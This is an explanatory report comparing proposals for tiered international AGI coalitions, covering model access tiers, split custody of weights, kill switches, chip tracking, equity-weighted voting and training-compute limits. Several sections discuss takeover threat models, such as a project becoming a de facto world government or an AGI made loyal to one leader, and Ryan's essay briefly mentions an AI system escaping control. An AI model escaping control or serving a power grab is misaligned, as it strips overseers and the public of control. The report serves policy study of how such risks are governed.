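# Multilateral AGI coalitions with tiered access: what members would receive, what they would give up, and whether the bargain holds

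## What a tiered AGI coalition would exchange

A tiered AGI coalition is a proposed group of states that would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) together and admit other countries in tiers. Countries in higher tiers would get more use of the models, more influence over decisions and, at the top, custody of the models. In exchange, they would stop training the most advanced models on their own, police misuse on their territory and withhold key technology from states outside the coalition. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that humans do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, and this report uses that definition.

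No such coalition exists. The closest existing arrangement is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed a declaration under it. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to follow within days, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The State Department's statement, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), proposes working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, "safe harbors" and security hubs, and resilience. None of these groups is assigned to build a model jointly or to limit what members train.

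The terms of the bargain therefore come from proposals, two of which are detailed. Forethought, a research organisation, published a draft treaty as unfinished work, and its author expects the specifics to be wrong. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) borrows from nuclear institutions, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and sketches a project that the United States would run with its allies. Belfield also says his paper contributes to a debate without settling it.

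### Models, weights and compute

An AI model of this kind is a file containing a vast list of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting the weights until its outputs improve. Once training ends, anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Running it is called inference, and it happens every time a user asks for something. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far.

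Training and inference both use compute, the chips and processing time that models run on. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times that of GPT-2. Training on that scale requires huge numbers of specialised chips, and many steps in their supply chain have only one to three companies. Most of the leverage in these proposals comes from that bottleneck, because the states that host those companies can influence who gets to train models.

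Inference needs chips as well. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) cites evidence that models do better at mathematics and reasoning when they get more compute during inference. Two countries allowed to use the same model can therefore get quite different results from it if one has more compute.

### The ladder of access

At the lowest level of access, customers use the model through an interface that the developer controls, either an app or an application programming interface (API) that lets their own software send requests. The model's weights never leave the developer's data centre. Customers can ask questions, build products and sometimes adapt the model within limits. The developer can monitor the traffic, refuse some kinds of request and close an account at once.

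The developer's government can also restrict access. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration blocked the AI developer Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The administration also asked American developers not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them before release, but dropped the request in October, as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) recounts. When a reporter asked how durable the new understanding was, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

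In June, G7 leaders discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to leading American models (The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*). In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration dictated which companies could use new models. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it also controlled which NATO members could use the models most capable in cyber operations.

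Reserved inference capacity would give a member a guaranteed amount of computing as well as permission to use it. A coalition could set aside a fixed share of its computing for a member's hospitals, ministries or firms, so that they don't lose priority when demand surges elsewhere. The member can plan around that share but doesn't own the machines. Dennis and colleagues note that cloud providers can grant, adjust or withdraw computing as they see fit. Providers could also classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model on the shared machines.

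A country has firmer access when the model runs on its own soil. In one version of Belfield's scheme, the project would securely transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each participating state. These licensees could then adapt the model to local uses and sell access at home. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the low-enriched product to power stations under inspection. Inspectors would have to watch for licensees copying the weights, or fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller set of data) in ways that give it dangerous abilities.

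The supplier could still switch off a model hosted abroad if the hardware allowed it. Belfield describes chips with a co-processor that needs a cryptographic certificate from another party. If that party stops signing certificates, the chips slow down or stop. He expected such features to take time to develop. Without them, a host government that seized the data centre could well keep what was inside.

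The right to buy frontier chips is an unusual tier of access because it includes no model. It can still be more valuable than an API, because a country with enough chips can run open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), adapt them, or train its own up to whatever limit the coalition sets. Forethought would let only members buy H100-class or better chips. Once the chips ship, sellers lose most of their ability to monitor them. Belfield would restore some of that ability with a registry that tracks each chip from factory to destruction, random audits, and location checks. These checks time a chip's reply to a cryptographic challenge, because the reply arrives late if the chip has been moved too far away.

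A supplier cannot recall an ordinary chip after delivery, but it can refuse to sell the next generation. Belfield thinks this matters a great deal, because chips become outdated within years or even months and a buyer cannot avoid the problem by stockpiling. Cutting off chip sales affects a buyer more slowly than cutting off API access, which takes effect the same day.

The highest tier of access is custody of the weights. Whoever holds a complete and usable copy can run it in private, remove its safeguards, train it further and copy it again. The original developer has no built-in way to detect this and cannot take the copy back. Dennis and colleagues argue that once a model has spread widely, recalling it is practically impossible, even if a safety problem turns up later.

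Forethought proposes splitting the model's weights among founding members rather than giving each a full copy. If the technique proves feasible, the project would encrypt the weights, give each founding member a part, and allow decryption only when two-thirds of them agree. No member could run the model with its part alone. The arrangement is meant to keep the United States from taking over the project.

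A supplier can therefore cut off use of a model but cannot take back copied weights. The power to cut off use reassures the supplier but worries the recipient. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country could build public services on shared models, come to rely on them, and then be threatened with losing them unless it adopts a policy the supplier wants. Handing over the weights would remove that threat, but it would also remove the supplier's means of responding to misuse of those weights. The supplier could still withhold later models from a holder who breaks the rules, which matters because the copy does not improve, but this helps little if the copy is already dangerous.

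### Access without a vote, and votes without access

A coalition could give members access to a model without giving them much say over the project that makes it. Belfield expects this arrangement for America's allies. Washington would notify and consult them, then make the decisions itself. Their influence would come from the terms they negotiated before joining and from their freedom to leave. His precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, which sorts partner countries into three tiers by how much they pay. Higher tiers get more technology transfer, more subcontracts and earlier places in the delivery queue. Companies that invest in Forethought's proposed project would similarly get profits but no votes. The proposal is less clear about whether non-member countries would have votes. One clause ties votes to equity, and some non-members would receive a little equity, but another clause describes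 influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents the reverse case. It is a draft treaty against prematurely building AI that far exceeds human ability. All parties to the treaty belong to the coalition, but its Executive Council starts with only the United States and China. Both must consent to any proactive decision, and the council approves inspections and can veto recommendations from the treaty's technical body. These two states would hold the power to restrain development, which differs from a right to use a jointly built model.

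Some governance rights give members physical control. Forethought proposes giving the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches in the project's data centres. A member could use a kill switch to stop everyone from using the AGI, but having one would not guarantee that member's own access.

Smaller countries have reason to want a vote as well as API access. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single signatory state. Dennis and colleagues treat "sharing governance" as a benefit in its own right. Few countries have much of a voice in AI governance at present. A UN count cited by Dennis and colleagues covered seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that only the G7 members belonged to all seven, while 118 countries belonged to none.

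### What members would owe

Members' central duty is not to train frontier models outside the project. Forethought sets the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, about fifty times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. To exceed it, a member would need the project's approval and would have to accept oversight showing that its model will not be able to meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change the limit as algorithms improve.

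The state where the user is located is responsible for policing misuse, because a foreign developer can close an account but has no power of arrest. That state would also have to license and supervise any local body that runs the models.

Members with higher tiers of access have heavier security duties. A state that only buys API access has little to guard beyond its login details, while a state that hosts model weights becomes a target for foreign intelligence services. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute, and wrote in 2024 that no company yet met the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal syndicates or insiders. Protection against determined states requires the top two levels, which can mean that staff must disclose their finances and family ties, ask permission to travel, and work in sealed, windowless rooms.

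Members would also report chip transfers, large data centres and planned training runs, and would refuse to supply outsiders. Forethought's proposal would exclude countries that are not "in good standing" (those that break the training limit or attack members) from all AI-related trade. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement is narrower and would bar large exports of advanced chips to states without approved safeguards.

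How much a coalition asks of its members depends partly on how large it wants to be. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a body that China proposed in 2025, contrasts clubs based on human rights and democratic values with a coalition that seeks the widest membership through access and development and accepts thin common norms in return. A tiered coalition tries to get some of the benefits of both by asking little of its bottom tier and a lot of its top tier.

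The table is a synthesis, and no single proposal contains all six tiers. The tier names are partly descriptive labels. The last column gives each row's origin.

| Tier | Access | Say in decisions | Duties | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded state | No AI-related trade with the coalition | None | None accepted | Forethought |
| Non-member in good standing | Paid API use of models the project opens up; trade in AI products; a share of profits | Little or none | No training above the limit without permission; no attacks on members | Forethought |
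| Approved chip importer | Large purchases of advanced chips | None in a joint project | Regulation of frontier AI at home; international safeguards; chip tracking | Belfield, Secure Chips Agreement |
| Consulted ally | API use, or weights that licensed bodies run at home | Consultation, no vote | A share of costs and resources; strict security | Belfield, allied project |
| Non-founding member state | The benefits of good standing, plus frontier chips and profits in line with investment | Votes in line with equity | Money or supplies; the training limit | Forethought |
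| Founding member | The same, plus one part of the encrypted weights | Votes, extra weight on major decisions, kill switches | Investment; the training limit; strong security | Forethought |

The order of the middle rows is debatable because a consulted ally has no vote but may have the weights running in its own capital, while a non-founding member has a vote but may only have access to the models through an API.

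### Joining and complying

Under the participation condition, a country will join only if membership is worth more to it than its outside option, meaning what it could have by staying out: open-weight models, a programme of its own, or a rival bloc's offer. Belfield describes one substantial outside option. America's allies could pool Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian talent, and cheap Canadian, French and Scandinavian power in a project without the United States. He calls this very much second best, partly because the East Asian allies depend on Washington for their defence.

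The compliance condition is that once a country has joined, keeping the rules must be worth more to it than breaking them secretly. Whether it holds depends on how likely others are to detect a breach and on what the coalition can still take away when they do.

An offer can give a country a reason to join without giving it a reason to keep complying, or the reverse. Full custody of the weights on the first day would be a very strong reason to join but a weak reason to comply, since a member caught cheating would keep the weights. The coalition can withdraw API access, but a country that fears arbitrary cut-offs will value that offer less when deciding whether to join. The same two conditions apply to the leading state, which hosts the strongest developers and most of the compute. It must prefer the coalition to going alone, and must still prefer it after the other members have given up their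 own programmes.

Supporters of joint projects also hope to prevent a race to the bottom, in which each party lowers its safety standards because the others might. The term covers several contests. Developers might cut tests short to release first, and Dennis and colleagues report the concern that benefit sharing could make this worse by putting more competitors at the frontier. Regulators might adopt lax rules to attract data centres; Belfield calls a state that does this a "compute haven", by analogy with tax havens. Governments with national projects might race because they fear strategic defeat, and security against theft may suffer along with testing. Rival coalitions could also compete for members by asking less of them. Ending one of these contests may not end the others. Forethought, for example, favours a coalition of democracies partly to reduce racing, but concedes that such a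 coalition is less likely than a UN-led project to include China, and that excluding China could itself lead to racing or conflict.

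## The case for a US-led project with limited rights for allies

One option for controlling AGI is a US-led project that gives a few allies a say over a short list of decisions. The most detailed version is Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation through which the United States and its allies built a global satellite network in the 1960s. Forethought describes the plan, which dates from January 2026, as work in progress, and does not currently intend to continue the line of research it belongs to.

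### Buying time and preventing a dictatorship

The argument begins with the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and capabilities rise far faster than human researchers could push them. If several developers reached that point together, none could easily pause to check whether its systems were safe, because a rival would overtake it. A developer with a monopoly could pause, and Forethought puts a very high value on pauses of even a few months, partly because AI systems would by then be available to do safety research. A monopoly would also make the model weights easier to guard, and would let the project develop helpful uses first and ban especially dangerous ones.

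To get far enough ahead, the project would first speed up by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks being able to stop and start development is worth it. However, the project would accelerate from its early years, while any pause would depend on what its leaders decide later and on nobody outside catching up.

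A monopoly on AGI also concentrates power, and Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that it could make the project a world government in effect. The project's governing board would have the final word on how the AGI behaves. If the intelligence explosion were large enough, the AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The project might then be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. Whoever controlled the project could then rule without fear of removal. Forethought calls the details speculative but says nobody can rule out an explosion of this size.

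Such a takeover would be harder if several governments shared control. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argued in a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian, but several are unlikely to do so at the same time. Countries that wrote an AI's constitution jointly would also be less likely to make it loyal to one of them. Wiblin's summary presents the coalition as safer than a US-only project, though not necessarily ideal.

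The central claim of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that most of the benefit of involving other countries comes from giving them real influence over relatively few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day.

Much of this case depends on the intelligence explosion being fast and large. In a footnote to the plan, its author writes that he has become more hesitant since first drafting it. He now thinks it more likely that a software-only explosion would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend). If he is right on both counts, a monopoly would bring less benefit but would still be dangerous.

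### Who joins, and on what terms

The plan has nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, have essential parts of the chip supply chain. Other governments, and companies worth more than $1 trillion, could join later by buying equity and accepting the rules. Forethought proposes that a small group of democracies form a bloc before negotiating with Washington, since they would have more bargaining power together.

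Taiwan makes the most advanced AI chips, so the reasoning that makes the Netherlands and South Korea founders should make Taiwan one too. Forethought leaves it out to improve the chance that China will join. Taiwan could still buy in as "Chinese Taipei". China would also be invited to buy in, but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes that the US would refuse. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands as currently irreplaceable in the chip supply chain, yet only ASML's home government would be a founder. If China stayed out anyway, the coalition would have gained nothing by denying Taiwan a founder's seat.

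Votes and profits would both follow equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would share 10%, half of it equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages to help pay for successive training runs. Companies and individuals could buy these shares too, but only countries would have votes.

Member countries would contribute money, services or supplies and observe the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on training outside the project. Belfield projected in 2024 that models around the level of a "GPT-6" would pass that limit in about 2028. The limit targets models that could automate AI research, because that ability could set off an intelligence explosion. A companion note in Forethought's series argues that a joint project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities and encourage others, such as forecasting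 and ethical deliberation. This might also make the arrangement easier for industry to accept if developers can separate the two kinds of capability, though the note expresses doubt that they can.

In return, members would get profits, influence and frontier chips. Non-members in good standing would get API access, trade in AI products and a small part of the profits. The project would also promise to give them a fair share of newly valuable resources and not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would get nothing. Forethought wants non-members to benefit from the project because a country facing exclusion has more reason to steal the model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or threaten war.

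The project would hire one or more existing companies to build the AGI and would own the resulting models. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The treaty would be provisional, and members would have to negotiate a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought argues that people will design better post-AGI institutions once they have had more time to think and have AGI to help them.

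### What the votes would allow

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. The draft treaty lists nine of these:

- which company builds the AGI
- what limits to put on the model's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave
- when to deploy a model
- when to release its weights
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
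- whether to turn away a willing applicant
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- how to enforce the agreement
- whether to amend the treaty

Pausing a training run is not on the list, although the monopoly's main purpose is to make pausing possible. Pausing might fall under a separate safety policy for scaling up models, which also needs a two-thirds vote. Changing the 10²⁷ FLOP limit is not on the list either, so the draft, read literally, lets the United States alone tighten or loosen a restriction that binds every member.

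The calculations in the rest of this subsection are this report's own, based on Forethought's percentages. If all the equity carries votes, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The other eight founders have 15, so the nine together narrowly pass the threshold with 67%. If the eight hold equal stakes, losing one would leave about 65%, and the United States would have to find votes elsewhere. The 14.7-point requirement is slightly stricter than the original Intelsat's, where Forethought reports that important decisions needed 12.5 points on top of the American vote.

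However, the eight allies could not block a decision by themselves. Blocking takes more than a third of the votes, so they would need over 18 more points from the countries in good standing and the states that had bought shares.

Private investors could remove even this check. If companies bought the entire 23%, only 77 points of equity would still carry a vote. The United States would hold 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5%, which is enough to take a major decision without any ally. It would reach two-thirds once companies held 22 of the 23 points. If unsold equity does not count, it would have two-thirds before anyone bought a share.

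| Equity that carries votes | US share | Share of all nine founders | Can the US alone reach two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | 67.0% | No |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 74.4% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 87.0% | Yes |
| Founders' equity only | 77.6% | 100% | Yes |

The plan does not specify how to treat nonvoting equity. If it counted toward the total, private buyers would have the opposite effect, because the United States would still need 14.7 points and only 25 would be left to get them from.

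In the plan's summary, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. That means six of the nine, so any four could block a decision regardless of how much equity the United States held. The Five Eyes countries would be one member short of six, and the four chip-supply countries could block a decision together. This rule is the main check on American power, but it is missing from the draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the vote share.

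A rough example shows how much depends on the founders' rule. Suppose an American president wants to make the AGI loyal to himself, and each of the eight allied governments independently has a one-in-ten chance of being willing to help. He needs five of them, and his chance of getting at least five is about 1 in 2,300. Under the treaty as drafted, with companies holding the 23%, he needs none. The 1 in 2,300 estimate is too optimistic, because democracies can become authoritarian at the same time, and an ally that depends on American protection might give in without becoming authoritarian itself. But without the founders' rule, the allies may have no chance to refuse.

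Countries outside the founding group would have very little say. Dividing 5% equally among about 190 countries gives each one 0.026%, roughly one two-thousandth of the American stake. Another 5% is divided by population, so a country with a tenth of the world's people would hold about 0.53% in total, still below the more than 1% of the investment required for a seat on the project's board. The money could still matter to a country as small as Tuvalu, though very little to Brazil. If the project earned $1 trillion in a year, the equal share alone would bring each country about $260 million.

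### Belfield's more gradual version

Belfield, who wrote his paper in 2024 and posted it in July 2025, builds up to a US-led project through three other institutions. The first is domestic regulation. When he wrote, some countries already required developers to report very large training runs. He would have governments move from notification to risk assessments, then perhaps to advance approval, with independent tests before release.

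An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards and check that countries follow them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote access to the technology it oversees. Belfield expects it to grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, and thinks it is more likely to be made up of US allies than to include China.

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, countries would need the agency's approval for large chip imports, which gives them a reason to submit to it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly allows nuclear exports only to states under IAEA safeguards. The most important companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group could run the scheme. The agreement would cover less than 1% of high-end chips, and a state that lost access could regain it by complying again.

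The joint project, a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading companies, would start with a pilot. The project would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one frontier model, and then decide every year or two whether to build something bigger. If the pilot went well, governments would draw in private developers by selling the newest chips to the project first, and eventually perhaps only to the project. Belfield prefers this to banning training elsewhere.

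| | Forethought | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | May buy in, but not as a founder | A partner from the start |
| China | Invited to buy in | Excluded, though later agreements on monitoring are possible |
| Allies' power | Votes on major decisions | Consultation and the freedom to leave |
| Data centres | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | In the US |
| Restraint on rival training | A treaty limit | Priority access to new chips |
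| Who judges outsiders | The project's voting shareholders | An inspection agency |

The last row may matter most to a country hoping to move up a tier. An inspection agency would judge the country against published standards. Under Forethought's plan, the shareholders would vote on its standing, so it could follow every rule and still lose the vote.

The two plans also differ on where to put the computers. Forethought spreads them out so that the United States cannot seize them all. Belfield thinks that scattered data centres would cost more, leak more easily and make it harder to convince rivals that no secret training was under way. He cites an experiment in which a model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was distributed. That model had 1.3 billion parameters, tiny by frontier standards, so the result is weak evidence of how much distribution would slow the training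 of a very large one.

Belfield also ranks the allied project against private development and a purely national project. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding adversarial races and resisting misuse, second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his judgements, and several assume that allies can restrain Washington. In his design they can do so mainly by threatening to leave, and that threat weakens once their chips and money are in American data centres.

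### Why Washington might agree

The United States has the strongest developers, so supporters of a joint project have to explain why it would share anything. Their first reason is cost. Belfield projected that by 2030 a single training run could use ten thousand times the compute of GPT-4, with data centres drawing five gigawatts and investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Allies could take on some of the debt. Under Forethought's plan their contribution would be modest, because founders invest in proportion to their equity. Eight allies with 15% between them would put about $75 billion into a $500 billion programme. Selling the other 23% would raise more, but private investors might well invest that much in a purely American project.

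The supply chain is a stronger reason. The United States could have built its satellites without allied technology, as Forethought points out, but it cannot currently make frontier chips without allied companies. A joint project could give American buyers priority, persuade TSMC and ASML to expand, and commit other countries not to supply states that are not in good standing. Belfield adds that allies have electricity and research talent, which they could otherwise put into a project of their own. Foreign researchers might also hesitate to help build something that would leave their own countries powerless. Forethought suggests that some of the best American researchers would be more willing to join an international project and tolerate its strict security.

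Belfield also thinks that including allies would make the project less frightening to China. A rival government may fear that one leader will order a surprise attack with advanced AI. Such an attack would be harder to prepare in secret if several governments were involved. The partners would also need records from each other, such as risk assessments and test results, and edited versions of these could reassure outsiders.

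Forethought's plan also lists threats that other countries could make if Washington went ahead alone:

- withholding chips and chip-making machines, or selling them to China
- forbidding their citizens to work on American AI projects
- closing their markets to American AI products
- building a rival project, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing
- at the extreme, cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war

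Forethought concedes that many of these demands look unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was near and feared losing all power to whoever built it. It considers two cases. In the first, American leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and the main attraction of a joint project is sharing costs. In the second, they expect an intelligence explosion, and both the gains from cooperation and the threats become much larger. A joint project is more likely in the second case, but Forethought thinks the first case is more probable.

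It also argues that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of Washington. The draft treaty does require little, since the United States might never need an ally's vote. The version with the founders' rule requires much more, because four allies could stop the United States from deploying a model it had largely paid for. Washington has more reason to reject that rule than any other, but the rule is also what makes the plan useful against dictatorship.

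If the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, allies that stay out would have almost no control over it and get few of its benefits, so even a small share looks good. They would then also have little reason to hold out for the founders' rule.

### Bureaucracy, leaks and the people left out

Forethought accepts that several governments would run a project more slowly than one. A slow project could fall behind competitors, and an incompetent one could lose control of its AI. The series proposes keeping allies out of daily management. This would leave fewer occasions for delay, but the worst ones would remain, since the choice of developer and the timing of deployment both need a supermajority. The F-35 programme, which Belfield takes as his model, is not an encouraging precedent either. He acknowledges that it is notorious for delays and cost overruns, even though the United States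 leads it.

Adding partners also increases the number of people who could leak or steal the weights. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who worked on the Manhattan Project and became perhaps its most important Soviet spy. But he notes that several Americans spied on the project too, and that Washington has since shared very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies. He proposes keeping the machines in the United States and letting American agencies run security. That would be harder under Forethought's plan, because half of the machines would be abroad.

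The membership is harder to defend. Forethought concedes that it is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but replies that nothing broader may be feasible as long as the United States has to agree. It also argues that wider membership would add fairly little. Moving from one ruler to a government that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while expanding from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Forethought adds that most of the people whose lives are at stake have not been born, and that neither arrangement represents them.

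This reasoning is a good argument against dictatorship, but a much weaker one for excluding more than seven billion people, who have no reason to measure their exclusion in powers of ten. The point about future generations applies equally to a coalition of any size, so it is not a reason to prefer a small one.

Forethought also cites a survey across 24 countries in which 64% of respondents said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project. The gap suggests that a global democracy might be more willing to accept an autocrat than a coalition of those countries would be. But the survey asked people how their own country should be governed, and someone who wants a strong leader at home could still object to a foreign one controlling AGI.

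## The case for one project open to every country

A US-led coalition can limit what its own members do, but it has much less control over the countries it leaves out. Supporters of a universal project therefore think unequal tiers are dangerous as well as unfair. Their main worry is China, which has the developers most likely to catch up with American ones. They also worry that some other countries could build advanced AI later or become compute havens.

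### MAGIC, the original proposal

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatories would ban training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP outside the facility and require cloud providers to block them. They would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them to states that had not signed or had broken the rules. Companies could still build narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging and fraud detection.

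This limit is a thousandth of Forethought's and about a twentieth of Belfield's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so the ban would have stopped other developers from training a model on the scale of one OpenAI had already trained. MAGIC would lower the limit further as algorithms improved.

Unlike Forethought's project, MAGIC would start slowly. Its researchers would try to match the abilities of existing models using designs they could prove safe, and would move on to more capable systems only if that worked. If it didn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence so far for these safer designs. They also admit that unsafe systems would probably beat safer ones in open competition, which is one reason they want MAGIC to have a monopoly.

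All signatories would share the benefits. The first benefits would be scientific results, such as medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share with another country. If the facility later built general-purpose systems that it judged safe, members would share the economic gains as well. The United States and China could start the project with a few supporters, but they would have to make an early, credible promise that every other country could take part. A country with a guaranteed place would have less reason to start a rival programme. The paper does not cover how members would vote or what share of the gains each would get.

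Even MAGIC would not give every country equal access. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that admitting everyone makes secrets harder to keep, so they suggest that all countries join the moratorium while only a small, vetted group of researchers works on the most advanced systems. Selection would depend on expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and international balance, so a member country could have none of its citizens working at the facility. The facility would also review research before sharing it, even with signatories.

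The timing of the bargain is also uneven. Members would give up frontier training at once, but the larger benefits might take many years, or never arrive if the facility could not make its systems safe. A government that fears losing control of AI might accept this because it would highly value the moratorium itself, but one that doubts the danger would be giving up a great deal for uncertain returns.

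Hausenloy and colleagues take encouragement from the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But industry could switch to safer chemicals that did the same job, whereas MAGIC would ban most advanced AI development before a safer version existed, in the hope of inventing one.

### A moratorium without a joint project

Two later works develop MAGIC's benefit sharing and its moratorium separately. Claire Dennis, one of MAGIC's three authors, co-wrote *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, which treats sharing as something governments could do without a joint project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, keeps the moratorium but has no facility for building AGI. It aims to halt progress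 before AI can automate AI research, and the halt could last for decades.

The draft sets these limits:

- Nobody may start a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs need neither.
- Anyone with more chips than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum in the draft agreement. The agreement sets the maximum low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because improving algorithms make any fixed amount of compute more productive. For the same reason, it also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier.

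An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Under the chip limit, someone with a small private cluster could therefore evade the approval rule fairly easily, but would need much longer to break the outright ban.

People could keep using current AI, and monitors would check that large groups of chips were running existing models rather than training new ones. The draft agreement concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead. Countries without advanced models might give up more in one respect, because they could use models that American and Chinese companies had already trained but could not lawfully train their own equivalents.

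The agreement would have two tiers. A country's tier would depend on whether it accepted and followed the rules, not on its wealth, alliances or form of government. Parties might receive help with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States outside would face export controls on AI chips and on the materials and equipment for making them, and possibly sanctions and visa bans. If they worked towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition would try to disrupt the work. To meet the participation condition, the draft therefore relies heavily on making it worse to stay outside.

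The draft agreement aims for worldwide membership because a smaller halt would not last. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too, the next closest competitor would probably need a couple of years. These loose estimates suggest that China's participation matters immediately, and that other countries' participation matters more the longer the halt lasts.

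### Would a universal body work?

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues against a closed group. His essay for the Toda Peace Institute responds to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants democracies to coordinate their AI rules, share chips with trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. Ryan replies that a biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI system that escaped control, would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. Inspectors need to see inside the places where these risks arise, and a group of friendly states cannot give them access to a rival's laboratories.

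His other argument is about legitimacy. Many developing countries have weak cyber defences and health systems that could not cope with a sudden outbreak, yet they appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits. Ryan thinks they are unlikely to cooperate with rules they did not help write. He cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an arrangement designed for rivals as well as friends.

The two arguments support different memberships. The need to see inside rivals' laboratories is a strong reason to include China but a weak reason to include a country with no advanced AI industry. The case for including such a country rests on fairness and on its cooperation in policing misuse. A coalition could get many of the safety benefits Ryan wants by adding China alone, but that would do nothing for the countries he says are most exposed.

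Critics of universal membership reply that a body open to every country would deadlock or have to make concessions to authoritarian governments. One of Ryan's own examples supports the first worry. Countries spent a decade negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft text. Ryan concludes that governments should start work on AI inspections early, but the episode also shows that one powerful state, even a democracy, can stop a broad agreement.

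If members deadlock before a moratorium exists, the race continues. Once a moratorium is in place, disagreement about building a more capable model leaves the ban standing, which supporters of a halt might welcome. They would still have a problem if better algorithms made the old limit too loose and members could not agree to tighten it. The draft agreement reduces this risk by starting with only two states on its council, but that gives up much of the equality that makes universal membership attractive.

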